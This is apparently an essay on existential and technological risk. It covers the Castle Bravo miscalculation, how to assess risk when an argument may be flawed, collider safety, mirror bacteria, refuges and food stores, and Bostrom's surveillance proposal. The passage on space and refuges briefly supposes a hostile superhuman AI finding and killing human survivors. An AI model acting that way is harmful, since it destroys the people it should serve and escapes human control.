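In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Bostrom reports that scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb released 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

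The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses the Castle Bravo miscalculation to question the wartime calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By 1954, American scientists knew more about fusion and had spent much longer on the Castle Bravo calculation than on the wartime one. Ord argues that when all of humanity is at risk, the chance of a major error should be below 1 percent, and he doubts that the wartime physicists met that standard.

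Comparing the ignition calculation with the Castle Bravo forecast is somewhat unfair to the physicists who checked for ignition. A forecast of a bomb's power has to be accurate, but they only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they deliberately overestimated the gains. An error by a factor of two and a half, as at Castle Bravo, would hardly have mattered at the temperatures a real bomb produces in air. But the Castle Bravo scientists left out an important reaction, and a wide margin protects less against that kind of mistake. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged the same weakness when they mentioned other ways the air might burn.

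### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a rule for such cases. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. The total risk is:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

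Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The first part of the sum is just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

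The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong roughly 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though patients' lives may depend on the dose.

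An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Castle Bravo's designers used a bad model that left out how lithium-7 would react. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If the theory, model and calculations each have an independent 99 percent chance of being good enough, the whole argument has a 97 percent chance.

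The least certain number in the rule is the risk if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the report's estimate at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Nobody can measure the first column, which depends on how plausible the disaster would seem without the argument against it. A mistake in a proof that the air can't burn wouldn't mean that it can, and most frightening ideas in physics would be false even if nobody had refuted them. The rule is therefore a good reason to distrust extremely small estimates, but it can't supply a reliable larger one.

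A second argument can greatly reduce the total risk if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, the total risk would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion. Bethe's comparison with the stars was partly independent, since it relied on astronomers' observations as well as nuclear theory.

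### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders have raised similar fears. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York reviewed the dangers of its heavy-ion collider in 1999, and the European laboratory CERN did the same for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) before it started up in 2008. Some people worried that a collision might create a speck of strange matter that converted everything it touched into more strange matter, or a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. In a third scenario, space would drop into a more stable state, starting a change that spread at almost the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path.

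Physicists replied that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. CERN's reviewers estimated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs on Earth alone. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Earth and the Moon should have disappeared long ago.

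This argument has two gaps. The first is that a cosmic ray usually hits a particle nearly at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole might come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. To fill this gap, physicists pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Cosmic rays strike these stars too, and many of the stars have survived for billions of years.

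The other gap is the selection effect that also weakens the evidence from the history of weapons, since nobody can live on a planet that has been destroyed. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before an accident could reach them. But the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that natural disasters of this kind probably strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

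Some statements about the risk went far beyond what this evidence supports. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. If the case for safety had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the risk would be one in a trillion, or 10<sup>28</sup> times Mangano's figure. Even then, the expected number of deaths would be less than one. The cosmic-ray argument is good evidence because it relies on what has happened in space, but no argument about new physics is reliable enough to justify a probability as low as 10<sup>−40</sup>.

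### Bacteria in the mirror

The same reassurance doesn't apply to things that have apparently never existed in nature, such as mirror bacteria. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

Biologists had harmless reasons to want a mirror cell. The body's enzymes break down mirror-image molecules slowly or not at all, so these molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and mirror cells might produce them cheaply. Some researchers were already working toward a mirror cell when they began to wonder what would happen if one escaped.

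In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could be catastrophic. One of them, Kate Adamala, had given up trying to build a mirror cell. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shapes of their molecules and cut up foreign proteins to identify them. Mirror proteins would be hard to recognize or cut, so the bacteria might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them.

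The group doubted that defenses would be enough. Some antibiotics would still work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others, but nobody could treat every forest, field and wild animal. Air filters and respirators might slow a pandemic, but they would not clean the soil. Designers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but someone could later remove that safeguard, and the bacteria could then escape in a laboratory accident.

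The danger from an escaped mirror bacterium would depend largely on how much food it could use. If the descendants of one cell doubled every day without limit, in 100 days there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> of them, roughly as many as all the bacteria on Earth. Real growth would be much slower, because a mirror bacterium could not use most of the sugars and amino acids around it. Skeptics think this might keep it from spreading far. The *Science* group replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left or right form, and that a mirror microbe capable of photosynthesis would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Releasing a mirror bacterium would not be a safe way to test who is right.

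Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss where research on mirror life should stop, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating it. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats behind its Doomsday Clock and noted that the world still had no plan for dealing with it.

Much of the disagreement is about how early to stop research. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in 2025 that a complete mirror cell was still far off and that broad restrictions would block useful medical research. The American biochemist Andrew Ellington compared an early ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Those who want limits generally agree that mirror molecules are harmless on their own. The harder cases are intermediate steps such as a mirror-image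 version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would help chemists make drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

If biologists had built a mirror bacterium without suspecting any danger, and it had devastated the world, that would have been a clear Type-0 catastrophe. Since the warning, anyone who makes one takes a known risk, so laws, funding rules and policing can do some good. But the warning has also spread the idea to people who want to cause mass death.

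### What could help when nobody knows the danger

People can't design a defense against a danger they have never thought of. Some general precautions would help by luck, as clean indoor air would if a supposedly harmless virus turned out to be deadly. But no shelter on Earth would survive the conversion of the planet into strange matter, so only settlements on other worlds could outlast it. Policing wouldn't prevent such an accident either, because nobody involved would be a criminal, and the state may even be protecting the experiment, as soldiers did at the Trinity nuclear test.

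The remedies therefore have to uncover the danger before anyone uses the technology. The most obvious remedy is outside review. Ord notes that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the ignition calculations, and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which may have made them less critical. He suggests that an independent group of atomic scientists could have studied the problem, and that a "red team" could have made the strongest case for stopping. If reviewers catch nine flawed arguments in ten, the total risk in the earlier example falls from about one in a million to about one in ten million.

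Review is harder when the technology is also a weapon. Publishing the details lets more people find mistakes, but it also shows more people how to build the weapon. A policy that reduces Type-0 risk can therefore increase Type-1 risk. Using reviewers with security clearance is a compromise, though they are more likely than outsiders to share the designers' assumptions.

Staged testing can reveal dangers that grow with scale. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes a May 1945 rehearsal for the Trinity nuclear test, in which scientists blew up about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material. A stray electrical signal set it off a quarter of a second early, and they lost some data. The blast also threw an estimated 98 percent of the radioactive material into the sky, far more than they had predicted. The rehearsal let them discover both mistakes before the real test, where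 such mistakes would have mattered more.

But the rehearsal could not show whether the air would burn, because TNT is not nearly hot enough. Small tests can't reveal a danger that appears only above some threshold. The Oak Ridge experiments were more informative because they isolated the feared step, the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, and measured it at a harmless scale. This approach works less well for mirror bacteria. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but a living mirror cell that escaped from a small experiment could multiply as well as one from a large one.

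Where testing is unsafe, researchers can hold back, provided they have some hint of the danger. Restraint is easiest when the benefits are modest or available in another way, as they may be with mirror cells, since chemists can make many mirror molecules without them. It is much harder during a war. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years to settle the question. With about 2.3 billion people alive, the expected toll was 23 million deaths, but they might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, which would make the disaster a Type-2a case.

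In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes looking for such hints systematically. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random and then relies on surveillance to control the results. Ćirković would map in advance which possible technologies lead to which others, as strategy games do, and mark the dangerous branches. The map would not have to be complete. A good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part by understanding how the main groups of parts fit together and which tend to fail. Forecasters could build the map from expert surveys, patents, computer models and studies of what known physics allows.

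Ćirković accepts that making the map may look impossibly complex, but replies that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. The example shows that people can do surprising things, but it also counts against the map, because Wright knew as much about aircraft as anyone and still misjudged where they would lead. A detailed map would also be dangerous, because it would show an attacker where to look.

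Mirror bacteria are the best evidence that mapping can work. Biologists identified the hazard by asking what a mirror cell would do outside the laboratory, at a time when they thought one was at least ten years away. They could do this because they already understood immune systems and had a specific organism in mind. Mapping is less likely to reveal a danger in a technology that everyone thinks they understand. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that their bomb contained lithium-7 but did not know it would more than double the size of the explosion.

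## Could refuges, dispersal and redundancy help where defense fails?

When nobody foresees a danger, or no defense can stop it, people can still prepare to survive the damage. They can aim to keep losses below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which means keeping more than 6.8 billion people alive and preventing a long economic collapse. A much more modest aim is to make sure someone survives to rebuild.

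Refuges are isolated, well-supplied places for outlasting a catastrophe. A refuge for 150 people might prevent human extinction, but it would not affect whether 15 percent of humanity died. Refuges are therefore a poor answer to Bostrom's main hypothesis, but a better one to a version he calls x-VWH, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

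### Spreading cities out and digging in

In 1946 Edward Teller and the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein proposed breaking up America's large cities into small towns or long, thin strips, so that no atomic bomb could kill very many people. The work would have taken about 15 years and cost a few hundred billion dollars, more than the country produced in 1946. In 1951 President Truman chose a far cheaper policy that left the cities in place and used tax breaks and defense contracts to encourage companies to build new factories away from likely targets.

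Larger bombs soon made even the ambitious plan inadequate. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. A 10-megaton hydrogen bomb is about 670 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches almost nine times as far and covers about 76 times the area. Millions of Americans did move out of the cities after the war, but mainly because of cars, highways and cheap mortgages.

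Switzerland had blast shelters for over 85 percent of its citizens by 1986, and later had room for everyone with a million places to spare, according to *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015). A 1978 law required builders of residential buildings to include a shelter or pay a fee. In 2006 the shelters were worth an estimated 12 billion Swiss francs, or about 1,400 francs per place. At $1,500 a place, shelters for all of humanity would cost $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's world output. *The four pillars* reports that Swiss and Finnish shelters now cover about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

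Beckstead repeats a newspaper's claim that Swiss shelters can withstand a 12-megaton explosion 700 meters away, which can't be right because the fireball alone would reach farther than that. The shelters would do more for people who were farther away and had time to get inside. They hold about four and a half months of food, enough to wait out the worst of the fallout but not several years of failed harvests.

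### Food without much sunlight

Several years of failed harvests could follow a large nuclear war. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. It would then spread around the globe and block sunlight for years.

Boyd and Wilson applied a severe forecast, which assumes 150 million tons of soot, to 38 island countries. In that forecast, food production falls by about 80 percent worldwide and by at least 97 percent in China, Russia and the United States. Only five of the islands could still produce 2,200 calories per person a day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Beyond their own populations, Australia could feed 85 million people and New Zealand about 4 million.

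Together, the five could feed about 120 million people. That would make extinction unlikely, but it is only 1.5 percent of humanity. The forecast is disputed. An estimate that Boyd and Wilson cite puts the soot from an American-Russian war at about 30 million tons, with a range of 14 to 66. At 27 million tons, American food production would fall by 59 percent, which would still be a disaster but would leave much more food than the forecast predicts.

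Keeping most people alive would require other sources of food. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that adequate diets from cheap substitutes look technically achievable if production expands rapidly. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) lists options such as seaweed, fungi grown on wood and protein from methane-eating microbes. Paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. But if the farms that still worked fed 2 billion people, substitutes would have to feed nearly 5 billion more to keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold, and no new food has ever spread that far within a year or two.

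Stockpiles could fill part of the gap while production grew. A person living on grain alone needs about 230 kilograms a year, so feeding 8 billion people for a year would take about 1.8 billion tons. At $250 a ton, that would cost $460 billion, not counting storage. The world already holds somewhat less than half that much grain, though much of it is on its way to market. Governments would have to buy the rest slowly, because a sudden rush would raise prices and leave poor people hungry now.

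### Seeds, knowledge and spare parts

Duplicate collections protect seeds cheaply. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, cost about $9 million to build and holds more than a million samples from seed banks around the world. When war cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015 and grew new stock in Lebanon and Morocco.

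The vault can preserve a crop variety, but it can't quickly supply enough seed to replant a continent. A sample holds about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed yields 30 more, three harvests produce 13.5 million seeds, enough to sow three or four hectares. Countries that want to replant soon after a disaster also need large local stores of seed.

Stored knowledge has a similar limitation. In 2020 the software company GitHub put 21 terabytes of computer code on long-lasting film in a disused Svalbard mine, but survivors without electricity would have little use for it. Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, expects that a hundred survivors could not sustain industry and perhaps not even farming. He suggests filling refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools.

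Large countries face a milder version of this problem if trade stops. New Zealand has plenty of food, but its trucks and farm machines need diesel, all of which it has imported since closing its only oil refinery. It also imports tires, lubricants and many spare parts. Boyd and Wilson warn that the country could slide back to something like 18th-century farming, although other writers had expected it to keep most of its technology.

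A second supplier for each part can make a factory much more likely to get everything it needs. Suppose a factory needs 20 imported parts and each has an independent 90 percent chance of arriving. The chance of getting all 20 is only 12 percent, but it rises to 82 percent with two independent suppliers for each part. The second supplier has to be somewhere the same disaster would not reach, though, and paying for it puts a company at a disadvantage in normal times.

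Redundancy in food and industry is the only one of these measures that could keep billions alive in many different disasters. Jehn and colleagues found no place that would withstand every kind of global catastrophe. Australia came closest in the 152 documents they reviewed, but it would still need trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target.

### A refuge for 150 people

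Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposes underground refuges designed so that survivors could restart civilization. Each would house about 150 people, far from any city, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms, fish tanks and supplies for at least a few decades. Survivors could no longer find easily extracted coal and oil, so the refuge would also store solar cells and manufacturing equipment.

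People would live in the refuge all the time, since anyone who arrived after an outbreak began might already be infected. The government would draft residents at random, as it does for jury duty, and replace them every year or so. New arrivals would spend a few weeks in quarantine. During a catastrophe, the door might open only if a majority of residents voted for it, so that one frightened person couldn't let in a disease.

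The yearly replacement is a weakness because each new group could bring in an illness that takes years to cause symptoms, which a few weeks of quarantine would not expose. Genetic sequencing of samples from new arrivals would reduce this risk, but only if somebody recognized the germ as dangerous.

Jebari compares the cost of a refuge with that of an Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and cost $2 billion. Even at ten times that cost, a refuge would be far cheaper than a Moon colony for 80 people, which Jebari roughly estimates would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* describes converted nuclear submarines as another of the most cost-effective options.

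### Refuges that fail together

Several refuges are safer than one, but the benefit is smaller if the same problem could destroy them all. If each of five refuges has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 97 percent (1 minus 0.5 to the power 5). If there is also a 20 percent chance of a shared fault that would destroy all five, such as a faulty filter they all bought from the same company, that figure falls to about 78 percent (0.8 × 0.97).

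| Number of refuges | Chance that at least one survives if failures are independent | The same with a 20% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

When refuges can all fail together, doubling their number from five to ten raises the chance that at least one survives by only two percentage points. Keeping five refuges and halving the chance of a shared failure raises it by almost ten. This is why Jebari, borrowing from safety engineering, wants protective barriers to be as different from one another as possible. For example, a bunker, a remote island and a submarine are better than three identical bunkers.

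### Would anyone else survive anyway?

Beckstead doubts that special refuges would add much, because some people already serve the same purpose unintentionally. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from modern society. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, each of which typically carries over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Most disasters would also leave many survivors elsewhere. A 1979 American government study estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population within 30 days.

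A refuge matters only if its residents survive a disaster and then contribute something to the recovery that nobody outside could. Beckstead found only two proposed disasters in which refuges might plausibly hold the only survivors, and was skeptical of both. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. The other is a war with cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. Nobody is known to have built one.

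The value of refuges depends heavily on how likely isolated groups are to rebuild civilization without them. If those groups already had a 95 percent chance, five refuges with a combined 78 percent chance would raise the total to 99 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, the refuges would raise it to 82 percent.

The best reason to think the second case is possible is that survival is easier than rebuilding. Beckstead grants that industrial civilization may have depended on a rare set of scientific and commercial habits, which uncontacted peoples do not share. Some isolated communities could not even maintain their population. Pitcairn Island in the Pacific is more than 2,000 kilometers from the nearest hospital that takes its patients, but *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024) reports only about 31 residents, around half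 of them over 60. Beckstead suggests that a refuge's main advantage might be organization, since it would have food, skills and equipment in one place while other survivors were scattered.

Islands also protect people from a pandemic only if they close their borders in time. *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic* reports that the influenza killed about 22 percent of Western Samoans. Nearby American Samoa kept ships out and had no deaths. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* warns that even well-organized governments may close their borders too late.

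### Sealing out a germ that lives in the soil

Distance might not help at all against mirror bacteria, which could spread through soil and dust without human carriers. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) consider sealed suits and shelters kept at a higher pressure than the outside air, so that air leaks out rather than in. They recommend building and testing prototypes.

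*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* describes an inflatable plastic room that could be set up in a garage or barn. Its author, who has started a company to make such shelters, puts the materials at about $7,700 per person for six people. If mirror bacteria became as common as microbes in a dust storm, which can reach 10 million per cubic meter of air, the filters for four people would have to stop about a trillion of them in a year. To keep the chance that even one got through at 1 percent, the filters could let in no more than one in 100 trillion.

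Filters arranged in series and tested at Los Alamos for containing plutonium dust let through about one particle in a trillion on average and one in 10 billion at worst. At those rates, between one and 100 bacteria would enter the shelter each year. Adding another filter might keep them out, but nobody has yet demonstrated the required performance.

Anyone who went outside would be in much greater danger. The best protective gear the author found reduces exposure about 50,000-fold. A person wearing it would still inhale 200 bacteria from a cubic meter of the contaminated air, which is roughly an hour's breathing.

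In a comment on *Last Line of Defense*, a similar proposal, a reader objects that mirror bacteria would mainly threaten crops and ecosystems, which shelters would not protect. Residents could store food and grow some indoors, but *The four pillars* concedes that staying inside is not viable long term. The shelters would be useful only if someone used the extra time to make the outside livable again, for example by developing new antibiotics and resistant crops.

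### When the whole planet is at risk

Beckstead considers refuges nearly useless against a hostile superhuman AI because it could find and kill the survivors. Hiding from it would be hard, partly because heat from a refuge's reactor could reveal the site. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, suggest carrying the heat away through groundwater or ice, but construction plans and supply orders would still reveal the site. A refuge might help if the AI released a virus and then stopped working, but only by protecting people from the virus.

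A settlement on Mars might outlast an accident that turned the Earth into strange matter, but only if the settlement no longer needed supplies from Earth. It would not survive an accident that changed space itself, because the change would reach Mars within half an hour.

Space settlements also take a long time to build, and they protect nobody until they are self-sufficient. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives an example in which Earth's population has a 1 percent chance of dying out in the next 100 years. A settlement that was ready today and had a 90 percent chance of outlasting the disaster would lower the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become self-sufficient, it would lower the risk by only 0.63 points, because it could not help with disasters in the first 30 years. A hostile AI could reduce the benefit further, since people on Mars would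 depend on computers for breathable air.

### Could refuges make things worse?

A refuge preserves knowledge of the black ball along with people, so the danger could return, as it does in Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb. Suppose civilization collapses again every time it recovers, and refuges give it a 78 percent chance of recovering from each collapse. The chance that it recovers five times in a row is 29 percent. Refuges can therefore postpone extinction in a permanently vulnerable world, but not prevent it indefinitely.

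The delay could still be valuable. At Bostrom's rate of one willing attacker per million people, a population of 10,000 would have only a 1 percent chance of containing one. Survivors would have many generations to build spread-out towns, stronger institutions or better defenses before their population grew large enough to make attacks likely again. They would also know what had destroyed the previous civilization, which might make them more willing to accept restrictions.

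People might also take greater risks if they expected someone to survive. Suppose refuges cut the chance that a catastrophe causes extinction from 100 percent to 22 percent, but make leaders so careless that catastrophes become twice as likely. The risk of extinction still falls by more than half, but the risk of billions of deaths doubles. For anyone concerned with Bostrom's main threshold, the refuges would have made things much worse.

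How much a refuge encourages recklessness depends on who gets a place in it. During the Cold War, the American government spent billions of dollars on bunkers for its own leaders, who also decided whether to risk war. Jebari's refuges would hold randomly chosen citizens, so a president would have no personal reason to feel safer. Stored food is harder to judge because it would protect a much larger share of the population.

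The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space could create more danger than it removes. Anyone who can steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer one toward it. A rock one kilometer across, arriving at 20 kilometers per second, would release about 65,000 megatons, more than 1,000 times as much energy as the largest bomb ever exploded. Deudney also expects distant settlements to develop their own interests and fears, with no world government above them. Two planets could then threaten each other much as the superpowers did in the Cold War, but with weapons that could end life on one of them.

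Supporters of settlement can reply that a small colony would depend on Earth for decades and would have little reason to attack it. Moving a large asteroid would also probably take years, which would give astronomers time to notice. These replies are fairly convincing for the first few decades, but they weaken as a settlement grows more independent, which it must do before it can serve as insurance.

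## What would preventive policing have to do, and could it work?

Refuges and food stores help people only after a disaster has begun. Preventive policing would have to stop the attack itself, even if the attacker did not fear prison or death.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's example of a system that could do this is the High-tech Panopticon, named after an 18th-century prison design that let one guard watch any inmate unseen. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag would continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would interpret the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the AI found something suspicious, a human "freedom officer" would watch the feed. The officer could ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. People could take the tag off only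 in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. AI and human supervisors would monitor the officers to prevent abuse. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would see everything people typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways governments could use such a system.

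Bostrom calculates that watching everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

The amount of human work depends heavily on how often the AI flags someone for review. Suppose each review takes five minutes and an officer works 2,000 hours a year. If the AI flagged each person once a year on average, the world would need about 330,000 officers. Monthly flags would require 4 million, and daily flags about 120 million. Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of this work. The system would send an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen people and forward it to the authorities if at least ten of them wanted an investigation.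 But if the AI flagged everyone once a month, each person would have to watch about 100 clips a month.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom presents his argument as one reason for stronger surveillance rather than a final verdict. He thinks the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, not the policing of opinions or minor crimes. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories.

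Readers often miss these limits, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the hypothesis as a dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. Ćirković also criticizes Bostrom's remedies but defends him on this point, because the measures Bostrom discusses grow with the size of the threat. But the misreading is understandable, since Bostrom himself writes in his summary for policymakers that a general ability to deal with black balls of this type "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

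Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the costs and benefits that Bostrom leaves aside and concludes that such surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. This does not contradict Bostrom, who offers no overall judgment.

### Why the system might have to come first

Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes an article, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The world might have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and winning political support for it would take even longer. Just making 8 billion tags would take almost seven years at the rate manufacturers sell smartphones, about 1.2 billion a year.

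This argument is weaker for bombs that each destroy one city, because people would survive the first attacks and would probably support an emergency program. In the earlier example, though, deaths reached Bostrom's threshold after only 18 months. The argument is much stronger for a virus that could kill billions from one release. But without smaller attacks as a warning, people would have little reason to accept surveillance in time, and Bostrom concedes that the political will might never appear.

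A system built in advance would also have to recognize a recipe that nobody had discovered yet. Once someone discovered it, engineers would have to learn the dangerous secret to teach the AI what to look for.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Bostrom considers a policy of jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would strongly support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a very accurate system. The table assumes that the system catches every plotter among 8 billion people.

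| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total | Per plotter, if there are 8,000 plotters | Per plotter, if there are 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 | 100 |

The figure of 8,000 plotters comes from Bostrom's guess of one per million people, which may be ten times too high. If it is, the system has to be ten times as accurate to reach the same ratio.

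The world's prisons hold about 11 million people, so jailing 8 million innocents would increase the number of prisoners by almost three-quarters. The errors would also add up. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year would flag about one in 200 over 50 years.

A milder response would make false alarms easier to bear. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of suspects might have to wear the tags, or that the state might only keep suspects away from dangerous equipment. Tags for 8 million suspects would cost about $1.1 billion a year at the price he assumes. Keeping suspects away from equipment might stop them from making a virus, but nobody could keep them away from glass, metal and batteries.

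### Plotters the system misses

When one successful attack could kill billions of people, missing a plotter is far worse than raising a false alarm. Questioning 8 million innocent people would do little harm compared with those deaths. But as with missile warnings, a system sensitive enough to catch more plotters would also raise more false alarms.

How many plotters escape detection depends on how long their plots take. Suppose surveillance has a 10 percent chance of detecting a plot on any given day. It would detect 99.8 percent of plots that took 60 days and practically all that took a year, but only 10 percent of those that took a single day. Of 8,000 plotters, about 14 would escape if each needed 60 days, and 7,200 would escape if each needed one day.

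This calculation assumes that each day brings a fresh chance of detection, but a plotter who has found a blind spot can go unnoticed every day. If one tag in 1,000 were broken at any moment, 8 million people would be unmonitored. Nearly all of them would be innocent, but a plotter would have good reason to break a tag, so the police would have to treat each broken tag as an emergency.

Nobody could easily check that the system was good enough. For a weapon that needs only one success, the system could miss no more than about one plot in 76,000, the standard worked out earlier. Testers could hire people to act out plots, but they would need about 228,000 mock plots without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the system met that standard. Even then, a real plotter might use a trick that the actors hadn't thought of.

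A country that refused to join would be a larger gap. A country of 10 million people would have about ten willing attackers at Bostrom's rate. If each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent. Plotters from elsewhere could also move there. Bostrom therefore says that even one state without adequate safeguards would be unacceptable, including one that refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy. He compares such a state to one that shelters pirates.

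### Preparations that look like ordinary life

Bostrom notes that the success of preventive policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from activities that should stay legal. By these criteria, some weapons are much easier to police than others.

| Preparation | What it resembles | Chance of telling them apart |
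|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Making fuel for power plants | Good, because it takes special equipment and a long time |
| Making a known virus | Ordinary biology | Fair, because few people have the skills and the DNA sequence may reveal the purpose |
| Collecting material for a large conventional bomb | Farming or mining | Fair, if someone compares the purchases with the buyer's real work |
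| Writing software for an attack | Security research | Poor, because both use the same tools |
| Assembling Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb | Repairing a lamp | Very poor until the last few minutes |

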